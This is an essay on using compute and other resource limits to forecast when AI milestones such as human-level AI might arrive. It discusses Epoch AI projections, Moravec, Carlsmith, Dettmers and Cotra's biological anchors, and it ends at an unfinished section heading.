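# Can a resource limit tell us when an AI milestone will arrive if its method is unknown?

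## How a resource limit is turned into a date

Forecasters often date an AI milestone, meaning a defined achievement that has not happened yet, by projecting the supply of a resource it needs. Nobody can yet describe the system that will first do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but analysts can count chips, power stations and dollars, and project those counts some years ahead. If the milestone takes more of the resource than any project will have in 2030, it will not arrive by 2030. It ought to have arrived by about 2050 if projects will have more than enough of the resource by then.

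In most such forecasts the resource is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, publishes the best-known projections. Its *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that, on current trends, the computer clusters behind the leading models of 2030 will cost over $100 billion and could support a single training run of about 10^29 operations. Suppose that projection is exactly right, but nobody knows how to build AI that does nearly all human intellectual work. A forecaster could then infer very little from the projection alone about when such AI will arrive, because the forecaster has to compare 10^29 operations with the number the milestone requires, and that number depends on the unknown method.

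### Compute and its units

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with a fractional part. FLOP counts a total and FLOP/s a rate, like miles and miles per hour. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the training took 246 million hours of work by H100 chips (a standard Nvidia AI processor), used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. Dividing the total FLOP by the chip-time gives an average of about 5.6×10^14 FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, a hundred thousand chips would complete the same total in a little over three months, and two hundred thousand in half that time.

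Training is the stage at which a model learns. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes it as trial and error on a massive scale. In his example, a neural network starts in a random state, guesses whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, and adjusts its internal connections after each labelled example so that it does better on similar cases. Running the model after training is called inference. A single use takes far less computation than training, but each further use takes more. The forecasts discussed here mostly concern training, so "the requirement" below means the FLOP that a training run would need.

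Forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the quantities are so large and so uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. A training run of 10^29 FLOP would be between three and four orders of magnitude larger.

### Three factors and a crossing point

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this type in 1988. He estimated from the workings of the retina that the human brain does about 10^13 operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, within about two years of his projection, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

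*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters, explains the failure with three factors. The first is the supply of computing power over time, which analysts can count and which looks steady on a graph. The second is the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to quantify. The third is how much computing power it takes to build the AI at each level of knowledge, "and about this we know almost nothing". Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that not knowing any one factor is enough to invalidate the whole prediction. Moravec had a good graph of the first factor but nothing comparable for the other two.

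Yudkowsky speaks of a product of three factors, but later in the dialogue he gives a more exact picture, in which a line for the hardware available rises, a line for the hardware required falls, and the AI becomes possible where they meet. In symbols, the milestone comes within reach at

T = the first time t at which S(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here S(t) is the supply, the compute that a leading project can obtain at time t. K(t) is the state of knowledge at that time. R(K) is the requirement, the least compute with which someone who knows K can reach the milestone.

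Only S(t) can be measured directly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, FLOP/s per dollar, and the length of the run, all of which have past data that an analyst can extrapolate. K(t) has no unit. Counts of papers or researchers measure effort, and a field can work hard without learning what it needs. Nobody can observe R for a milestone that hasn't been reached, and present evidence gives at most a weak lower bound. If leading projects have used their compute on the best ideas available and the milestone is still missing, then R has so far been larger than the compute they used.

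R may also be infinite. If no method based on current knowledge would reach the milestone at any scale, S can't reach R however much it grows, and the date depends entirely on when someone has the missing idea.

The milestone also only becomes possible at the crossing, and it can come some time after T. Karnofsky points out that a training run takes researchers and experiments as well as processing power, and that someone has to find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the task that matters.

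Some forecasters measure the same crossing in dollars. Karnofsky summarised a report by Ajeya Cotra that dates transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, to when AI laboratories can afford to train a model somewhat larger than a human brain on the hardest human tasks. When he wrote, that training would have cost around a million trillion dollars. The report allowed spending to grow to $1 trillion and beyond. For $1 trillion to be enough, cheaper chips and better software would have to cut the cost by a factor of a million.

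### Three meanings of "bound"

People who argue about AI timelines use "bound" for three different amounts, and a forecaster who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion even when the number is correct.

A minimum requirement is an amount of a resource below which no method could reach the milestone. R can never fall below this minimum, whatever researchers learn, so the milestone cannot arrive before the year in which supply reaches the minimum. Much of this inference's appeal is that it requires no guess about the method. The main difficulty is showing that the minimum holds for methods nobody has thought of.

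An amount of compute is sufficient if at least one method would succeed with it, though that method may be unknown. R falls to the sufficient amount only once somebody has found that method or another that needs as little compute. Until then, a project could have several times that amount and still be unable to reach the milestone. To get a latest date, a forecaster must also assume that researchers will find such a method by a certain year and that a project with enough compute will use it to reach the milestone.

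A current-method requirement is an estimate of what the best method known today would need. It is the easiest of these numbers to produce, because an analyst can extend the trend from existing models. A better method might need far less, and today's method might fail at every scale, so the estimate is neither a minimum nor a guarantee of success. Karnofsky writes that the objection he hears most often from people who think Cotra's forecast is too early is that trial-and-error training will never produce human reasoning, however large the model. He thinks they may be right but would not bet on it.

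| Amount | Meaning | What follows for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | No method works with less | An earliest date: the year supply reaches it |
| Sufficient amount | At least one method, perhaps unknown, works with this much | A latest date, but only with added premises about when someone finds and uses the method |
| Current-method requirement | Estimated need of today's best method | Neither an earliest nor a latest date by itself |

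Few forecasters claim a strict bound in either direction. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an invented opponent proposes a softer version: human-level AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers do ten million operations per second, and likely to have arrived by the time they do ten quintillion. Yudkowsky replies that a range so wide could contain the right answer by coincidence. The range covers twelve orders of magnitude, so hardware would take forty years to cross it at the pace the dialogue assumes, which is three orders of magnitude every ten years.

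### An example with a fixed requirement

The arithmetic is easiest to see if knowledge stands still. In reality better methods lower the requirement, but let R be a constant for the moment, let supply start at S₀, and let it multiply by g every year. The crossing then comes after

T = log(R / S₀) / log(g) years.

The calculation starts from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP and assumes growth of 5x a year. A requirement of 10^30 FLOP is 2,000 times the starting point. Dividing the logarithm of 2,000 (3.30) by the logarithm of 5 (0.70) gives 4.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for a requirement just above the starting point and for one far beyond it. It also includes growth of 4x and 6x a year, the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for its estimate.

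| Fixed requirement | 4x a year | 5x a year | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 10^30 FLOP | 5.5 years | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 15.4 years | 13.3 years | 12.0 years |

The requirement in the bottom row is a billion times the one in the top row, but at 5x a year the two dates are about thirteen years apart, because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement. Each further order of magnitude takes about 1.4 years at this constant pace, so a forecaster who has the requirement wrong by a factor of a thousand has the date wrong by 4.3 years. Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec defends himself the same way, arguing that even if his estimate of the brain is off by three orders of magnitude, that is only ten years of Moore's Law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power.

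People try to date an unknown invention from a resource mainly because the logarithm shrinks errors in the estimated requirement. Even if experts know the requirement only to within a factor of a million, they can still narrow the date to a decade or so. But this works only if the requirement exists and is finite. If the missing piece is an idea, the error can't be expressed as a factor, so the logarithm can't shrink it.

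### How solid the inputs are

Estimates of the growth rate have changed little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. An earlier Epoch analysis of training trends recommended a figure of 4x to 5x.

The starting figure is weaker. It dates from September 2025 at the latest, because it appears in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question opened that month on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. For Grok 4, it used known details of the previous model, Grok-3, and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. When a developer releases too little information for that kind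 of estimate, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. An error of that size in the starting figure would move every date in the table by about six months.

If the largest run had grown 5x a year from 5×10^26 FLOP in September 2025, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP around February 2026 and reached about 3×10^27 by November. Yet Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Larger runs may be secret, since Epoch's database covers only publicly known models. Companies could also be spending their compute differently. Epoch AI counts only a model's final training run, and by that measure GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more on GPT-5 once its experiments are included. The largest published run is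 therefore a low estimate of S(t), the compute a project could obtain if it chose to. If supply has kept to the trend, the example's dates of mid-2030 for 10^30 FLOP and about the start of 2039 for 10^36 still hold. If supply has stayed at 5×10^26, all the dates move more than a year later.

The more serious problem with the date for 10^36 FLOP is the cost of the run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training grows 3.5x a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's $490 million, the run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $180 billion, which is in line with Epoch's own projections for 2030. The run of 10^36 FLOP would cost about $8.5 quadrillion, dozens of times what the world produces in a year. Growth will have slowed long before then, so forecasters should not read 13.3 years as a prediction.

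Slower growth also makes the date more sensitive to errors in the requirement. Few technologies have grown as fast as AI training compute. Epoch AI gives 2x a year for mobile phones at their peak and 1.5x for solar capacity. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, and Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories' growth to be tied more closely to total production once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. At 2.5x a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by 7.5 years instead of 4.3. At the solar rate, it moves the date by 17 years. If supply stopped growing, a forecaster would need to know the requirement almost exactly, because a project with only half of a fixed requirement would never reach it.

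## Minimum requirements: can a shortage rule a milestone out?

To rule a milestone out until some year Y, a forecaster has to establish four premises:

1. Every method that could reach the milestone uses the resource.
2. No method can reach it with less than some known amount M.
3. No project has M today.
4. No project will have M before year Y.

If all four are true, supply can't meet the requirement before Y, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise.

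The two claims about supply are the easiest to check. Analysts know the compute of leading projects only roughly, and a government could spend ten times more than the trend suggests. But if supply grows 5x a year, having ten times more than expected brings forward the date it reaches M by only 1.4 years, which hardly matters if M is a million times larger than today's supply.

Any AI that runs on a computer needs some compute, but data is less safe to treat as a requirement for every method. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, partly on records of human games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned the game purely by playing against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A forecaster in 2016 might have wrongly thought that records of human games were indispensable.

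Finding the amount M is the hard part, because measuring existing systems can't establish it. People have tried to get it from the laws of physics, the human brain, the limits of chips and a mathematical proof.

### What physics excludes

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found in 1961 a minimum that applies to any machine that erases information. A memory cell holding one bit is in one of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell into a fixed state whichever state it was in before. Two possibilities become one, and the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this comes to

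E = kT ln 2 = 1.38×10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10^-21 joules per erased bit.

Cooling the chip doesn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator needs at least as much extra energy as the chip saves.

This minimum applies to erasing a bit, whatever the computer's design. To get a minimum for an AI milestone, a forecaster would also need to know the fewest bits a successful method could erase, and nobody does. The number might even be close to zero, because Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation reversibly and erase almost nothing. No commercial chip works that way, but a forecaster making a claim about all possible methods has to allow for it.

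Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply that its training used about 2.2×10^-12 joules per FLOP. If we ignore reversible computing and assume that each FLOP erases a thousand bits, that is nearly 800,000 times the Landauer minimum. At that minimum, the electricity that trained Grok 4 would be enough for about 4×10^32 FLOP. Even the run of 10^36 FLOP from the earlier example would need only about 800 terawatt-hours, less than 3% of the electricity the world generates in a year. The Landauer limit rules out some extremely large computations, but no training run that forecasters expect in the next decade comes close to it.

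### Whether the brain sets a minimum

The human brain's computing power is enough to do everything people do intellectually, but it may not be the minimum required. The brain is the only known system that can do all of this, and a single example can't show that a system with less computing power would fail.

Yudkowsky goes further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, saying he is confident that a mind as capable as a human one could run on fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. One of his reasons is that brains are slow and parallel. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, anything a brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than about 100 sequential steps. A chip does around a billion sequential steps every second. It can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them in turn, but a thousand slow units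 can't in general imitate a thousand steps that each depend on the one before. Some tasks that take the brain an enormous number of operations should therefore take relatively few on a chip.

He similarly argues that precise hardware can easily imitate noisy hardware, but that the reverse takes many components. For example, a circuit of neurons that added 16-bit numbers exactly would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors to do the same.

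His remaining argument is about waste. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again, and Yudkowsky puts the brain's computation at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier, which may be close to 100% efficient but has been evolving for over 1.5 billion years. General intelligence is far younger, and he expects its software to be less than 1% efficient. This argument is weaker evidence about compute than the other two, because a neuron that wastes energy on each operation isn't necessarily doing more operations than it needs. He is reasoning by analogy that if evolution left that much waste in the hardware, it probably left some in the algorithms.

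The physicist David Wolpert also thinks neurons waste energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he says a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, and he expects this process to be very far from the theoretical limit of energy efficiency.

Jacob Cannell disagrees about the hardware. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022) he argues that the brain is close to the best that physics allows. The *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes his position as the radical claim that the brain is on the Pareto frontier for speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, meaning that no design could improve one without worsening another. Cannell says Yudkowsky used the wrong standard of comparison, because a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes far more energy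 than flipping a binary switch. Sending signals along wires takes even more energy, and Cannell thinks this accounts for most of the energy any computer uses, biological or not.

Cannell also argues that the Landauer figure is too low for practical use because it ignores errors. Heat will sometimes flip a stored bit unless an energy barrier holds it in place, and he puts the energy needed to erase a bit reliably at about 50 times kT ln 2. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, rejects his analysis of energy, including this factor. Cannell answered that he had taken the point from Landauer and several later papers. The dispute is over whether a machine has to lose the energy it puts into the barrier or can recover it when it lowers the barrier.

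Who is right matters little for dating a milestone. With Cannell's factor of 50 and a thousand erasures per FLOP, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would need about 40 gigawatt-hours, an eighth of what training Grok 4 used. More importantly, Cannell lists software as one kind of efficiency but says his essay doesn't directly address it. A brain could add up weighted signals as efficiently as physics allows and still run a wasteful algorithm, in which case an AI could reach the same result with fewer operations.

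Cannell argues that the brain's energy efficiency is near the physical limit, and he treats this as an argument for short timelines rather than delay. If the brain is near that limit, its small power supply restricts how much it can compute. He concludes that it can't be doing much more than current GPUs (the graphics processors on which developers train AI), which gives him a low estimate of what AI needs.

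### Dettmers on the limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, who works on making AI efficient at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes a more recent impossibility argument that starts from chips. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do everything humans can, have forgotten that computation is physical.

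Dettmers starts with memory. A processor has to fetch numbers before it can do arithmetic on them, and he says the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic much more efficient but have helped far less with movement, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations per second, but its memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough for the chip to be useful.

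He thinks GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. The gains since then came from features that a manufacturer can add only once, such as special circuits for matrix arithmetic, faster memory, and numbers stored in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers bases the forecast on this and on diminishing returns, meaning that each equal step in AI performance takes a multiple of the previous resources. While chips were improving exponentially, developers could get those multiples without multiplying their spending. Dettmers says they no longer can, and that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

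Even if Dettmers is right about chips, his argument limits supply without estimating M, the amount that AGI would need. A supply limit rules a milestone out only if the milestone requires more than that limit. To argue that it does, Dettmers relies on his judgement that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to physically optimal, and that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. That judgement is about the methods researchers know and close variants of them. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, which he expects to be too expensive for robots to learn, so part of his case doesn't apply to a milestone defined by intellectual work.

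Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he points out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models people judge today were trained on older hardware, before the largest clusters of new chips came into use. Both points count against a wall in 2026, but raising training use from 20% to 100% would give only a 5x gain, equal to one year of growth at the recent pace. Fu and Dettmers's debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), also covered designs other than the transformer that are already appearing in real systems. Dettmers's essay dismisses such designs as different approaches to the same problem.

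According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown 5x a year and training cost 3.5x, so compute per dollar has grown about 1.4x a year. Dettmers would attribute much of that gain to features that can't be repeated. Even if he is right and the gain stops tomorrow, spending growth alone would still multiply compute by 3.5 a year, and each tenfold increase would take 1.8 years instead of 1.4. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would take over four years to rise from Grok 4's $490 million to $100 billion. Scaling would continue until developers ran out of money, probably well after 2027.

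Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* gives a later date for the end of progress in chips. Its model, fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, predicts that progress will stop between about 2027 and 2035 because transistors will be too small to shrink further. It predicts a final peak of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers. The chips that trained Grok 4 already averaged about 5.6×10^14 FLOP/s, but only because developers now train with less demanding operations on shorter numbers, which the single-precision limit doesn't cover. Epoch AI allows for this sort of surprise by restricting its forecast to current transistor-based GPUs without "paradigm-altering technological advances".

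It is too early to judge Dettmers's own forecast, because one to two years from his essay is December 2026 to December 2027. Epoch AI still lists no training run larger than Grok 4's, but models released in 2026 have kept improving on those of 2025, so results don't yet show progress stalling. Continued improvement wouldn't refute him by itself, since it could come from better methods or from running models for longer after training.

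Dettmers had made a similar forecast as a doctoral student, writing in a comment from about 2020 that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. He expected chips to hit hard physical limits "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much. He allowed for two more orders of magnitude of capability, and one or two more from networks that scale better across many chips. Training compute has grown by about three orders of magnitude since GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, which is within that allowance. But models kept improving well beyond a couple of years. He also made an exception for quantum computers, which he thought might overtake classical ones in 2035, so he wasn't claiming to cover every method.

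A limit on chip technology also leaves room for progress through better software and the production of more chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats all three as separate sources of growth, each with its own limit. Dettmers's own *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of progress through software. It describes raising a small open model's score from about 0% to 24% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, without making the model larger. Much of the gain came from correcting function names the model had miscopied and tags it had left unclosed.

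### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a limit that covers every way of learning from data, including ways not yet invented. They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with the behaviour a human might show in them. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks human-like behaviour more often than chance would by a non-negligible margin.

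They then show that anyone who could do this efficiently could also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. In that problem, someone draws examples from an unknown source and has to tell whether a short program fits the source perfectly or no short program does better than chance. A reliable learning method would settle this, because one could test whether the program it produces beats chance on fresh examples. Because that problem is believed to be hard, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any polynomial as the situations become more complex. They claim only that nobody can feasibly find the right program by learning it from data, not that human cognition is impossible to compute.

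In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and colleagues' proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The problem they prove hard involves arbitrary sources, including ones constructed to be as difficult as possible, whereas human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of regularity. To apply the result to human behaviour, they would have to show that it is as hard to learn as those constructed cases, and they haven't. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical definition of "human-like". It would also have to account for the fact that each learning system favours some patterns over others, which can make it good at the patterns that occur in practice and bad at the rest.

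This objection seems right to me, and chip design offers a parallel. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet engineers checking chip designs use software every day to solve instances with very large numbers of variables. The software works because chip designs don't produce the worst cases, which are still hard.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would be of little use for predicting when AI will arrive. It describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, but not how many FLOP a human-sized problem needs. Without that number, we have no M to compare with supply and can't work out when supply would reach it. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI whose designers work out part of the program themselves, though it comes closer than Dettmers to a claim about all methods.

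### Two older limits

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a retired professor of chemistry who had taught Ernest Rutherford, argued that shooting anything to the Moon was impossible. His arithmetic was correct. To escape the Earth's gravity an object has to reach about 7 miles a second, or 11.3 kilometres a second, and a gram moving at that speed has a kinetic energy of

½ × 0.001 kg × (11,300 m/s)² ≈ 64,000 joules, or about 15,000 calories.

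Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive Bickerton considered, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that it had only a tenth of the energy needed to escape the Earth, even if it carried nothing else.

He wrongly assumed that the explosive itself had to escape the Earth. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground and leaves the exhaust behind, so the energy from many grams of fuel can go into one gram of payload. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant equation in 1903: the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. If all of nitroglycerine's 1,500 calories per gram went into the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Reaching 11.3 kilometres a second would then take a starting mass about 24 times the final one, ignoring air resistance and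 the pull of gravity during the climb. That is a large but possible ratio of 23 grams of explosive for each gram that escapes.

The Soviet probe Luna 1 escaped the Earth in January 1959 on kerosene and liquid oxygen, which together release less than a sixth of the energy per gram that Bickerton had thought necessary. His 15,000 calories were a true minimum for each gram that escapes, but he applied them to each gram of fuel. Dettmers risks a similar mistake in moving from what one chip can do to what AI can do, because a project can use more chips, just as a rocket can carry more fuel. Dettmers addresses this by arguing that the extra chips will soon cost too much.

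Lord Kelvin was more careful when he asked, in *On the Age of the Sun's Heat* (1862), how long the Sun could have been shining, given the energy sources physicists knew. Chemical reactions would have lasted only about 3,000 years. The best source he knew of was gravity, which releases heat as matter falls together to form the Sun. In modern figures that energy is about GM²/R, or 3.8×10^41 joules, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. The Sun gives off 3.8×10^26 joules a second, so the supply would last around 30 million years. Allowing for uncertainty about the Sun's interior, Kelvin judged that the Sun had most probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

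The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. It runs on nuclear fusion, which turns about 0.7% of the mass of the hydrogen it uses into energy, enough to power it for about 10 billion years. Arthur Eddington suggested fusion as the source in 1920, and Hans Bethe worked out the reactions in the late 1930s, more than seventy years after Kelvin's article.

Kelvin had left room for such a discovery. He wrote that people could not count on the Sun's light for many million years longer "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". He attached this exception to his forecast of the Sun's future, but his estimate of its past needed it just as much. He was right that no source he knew of could have kept the Sun shining for billions of years, but the limit on its age that he called "almost certain" was too low by a factor of nine because it didn't allow for unknown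 sources.

### Why strong minimums are usually low

A minimum that holds for every method can be based only on what all methods share. Ways of building a mind that nobody has thought of yet may share little more than the laws of physics, which would allow a run of 10^30 FLOP on less electricity than xAI used for Grok 4. To get a minimum high enough to delay anything, a forecaster has to assume more, for example that the AI will be a transformer trained on GPUs, that a spacecraft carries its own fuel, or that the Sun's energy comes from a source already known to science. Each of these assumptions describes a method, so the resulting minimum applies only to how long that method will take.

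Such a number can still make an early date less likely. If every known method needs a million times the available supply, the milestone requires either far more supply or a new idea, and new ideas can take decades, as fusion did. But the forecaster then has to estimate the chance that someone finds the idea before year Y, and can't get that estimate from the shortage.

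## Sufficient amounts: what brains and evolution show

Nature has already produced general intelligence with finite resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and takes a few decades to learn what an educated adult knows. Evolution produced that brain within roughly 600 million years of the first neurons, using a huge but finite number of animals. If a computer can imitate these processes well enough to get the same result, then a finite amount of computation is enough for AI that does nearly all human intellectual work.

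This existence argument doesn't depend on any theory of how intelligence works, but it assumes that a computer can imitate whatever matters in a brain. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose disputed this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), arguing that human mathematical insight relies on physical processes no computer can reproduce. Few neuroscientists or computer scientists accept his argument, and forecasters mostly take the assumption for granted.

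How much computation is sufficient depends on what the engineers already know. If they had a complete design for an adult brain, they would only have to run it, at perhaps 10^15 FLOP/s. If they knew how a newborn's brain is wired and how it learns, they would also need enough computation for its upbringing, about 10^24 FLOP. If they knew neither, but could set up something like natural selection, they would have to run the whole search, which the best-known estimate puts at 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 times as much as the upbringing.

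### Running a brain

Moravec's 1988 estimate of 10^13 operations a second came from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the method in full and got a figure ten times higher. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

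100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

The first half of this calculation is unusually good, because engineers had written programs that did roughly the retina's job. The scaling from retina to brain is much weaker. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of by size would give only 10^12 instructions per second. He checked his answer against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3×10^12 instructions per second. His answer is consistent with this if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible but nobody has measured.

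The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computation by counting its parts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2×10^16 calculations per second. But 200 times a second is close to the fastest a typical neuron can fire. The average is somewhere between 0.1 and 2 times a second, and using it would cut Kurzweil's total by a factor of at least 100.

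The most thorough estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method multiplies the number of synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other (10^14 to 10^15 of them), by how often signals cross each one and the FLOP needed to imitate each crossing. Carlsmith concluded that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would cover both this signalling and learning, and that the brain's other chemical signals wouldn't add much. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, his employer, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

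Most of these numbers are small by the standards of a leading AI project. Two H100 chips, running at the speed they averaged in training Grok 4, provide more computing power than Carlsmith's central figure, and fewer than 200 exceed the top of his range for neural signalling. Memory might be harder to supply than arithmetic. If each of 10^14 synapses stores one byte, as Moravec assumed, the brain holds 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100 chips.

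### One lifetime of learning

A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain has done about 10^24 FLOP by then. Carlsmith's wider range gives a total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

AI developers have already passed this amount. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about 20 times the central figure of 10^24 FLOP and training Grok 4 took 500 times, yet neither model could do nearly all human intellectual work. If 10^24 FLOP is sufficient, developers lack the method.

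A newborn's brain is part of that method, and the lifetime figure leaves out the search that produced it. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay by the blogger meanderingmoose, points out that counting only a lifetime's learning treats the newborn brain like a randomly initialized neural network. Babies may instead be born with a sense of what faces look like, how objects move and how languages are structured. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so engineers wouldn't have to write very much to copy this inheritance, but they would have to know what to write.

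Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the report that Karnofsky summarised, used the lifetime figure as one of six starting points and multiplied it by about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the computer game StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She doubted even the adjusted anchor, because companies had not yet trained transformative AI, though the anchor implied a real chance that they could already afford to.

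Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, argued that the factor of 1,000 might be far too high. He imagined that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from today's neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm but haven't yet discovered it. If so, the amount of data GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed is weak evidence of how much the new algorithm would need, and it should learn from about as much experience as a person does. This would also explain why no company has trained such a system, since nobody has found the algorithm.

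Byrnes adds that Cotra counts the inefficiency of machines twice. Carlsmith had already converted neurons into FLOP, and Byrnes roughly estimates that running 10^15 FLOP/s on chips would take about 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's power. That figure already reflects the inefficiency of machines, so multiplying it by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, because human artefacts are generally worse than biological ones would count the same inefficiency again.

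Byrnes expects the factor to be well below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly longer. A loop of 30 neurons might only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace it with one line of code for a sine wave. If the brain's learning algorithm simplifies in the same way, training could take much less than 10^24 FLOP. He thinks there is more than a 25% chance that training would cost under $10 million.

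He says he doesn't exactly believe this scenario's assumptions, and he offers no evidence for them. The conditional argument is still strong, because Cotra's multiplier describes how today's networks learn and there is no good reason to apply it to a method that works differently. But the low compute requirement comes entirely from assuming that someone has made a major discovery.

### Cotra's six anchors

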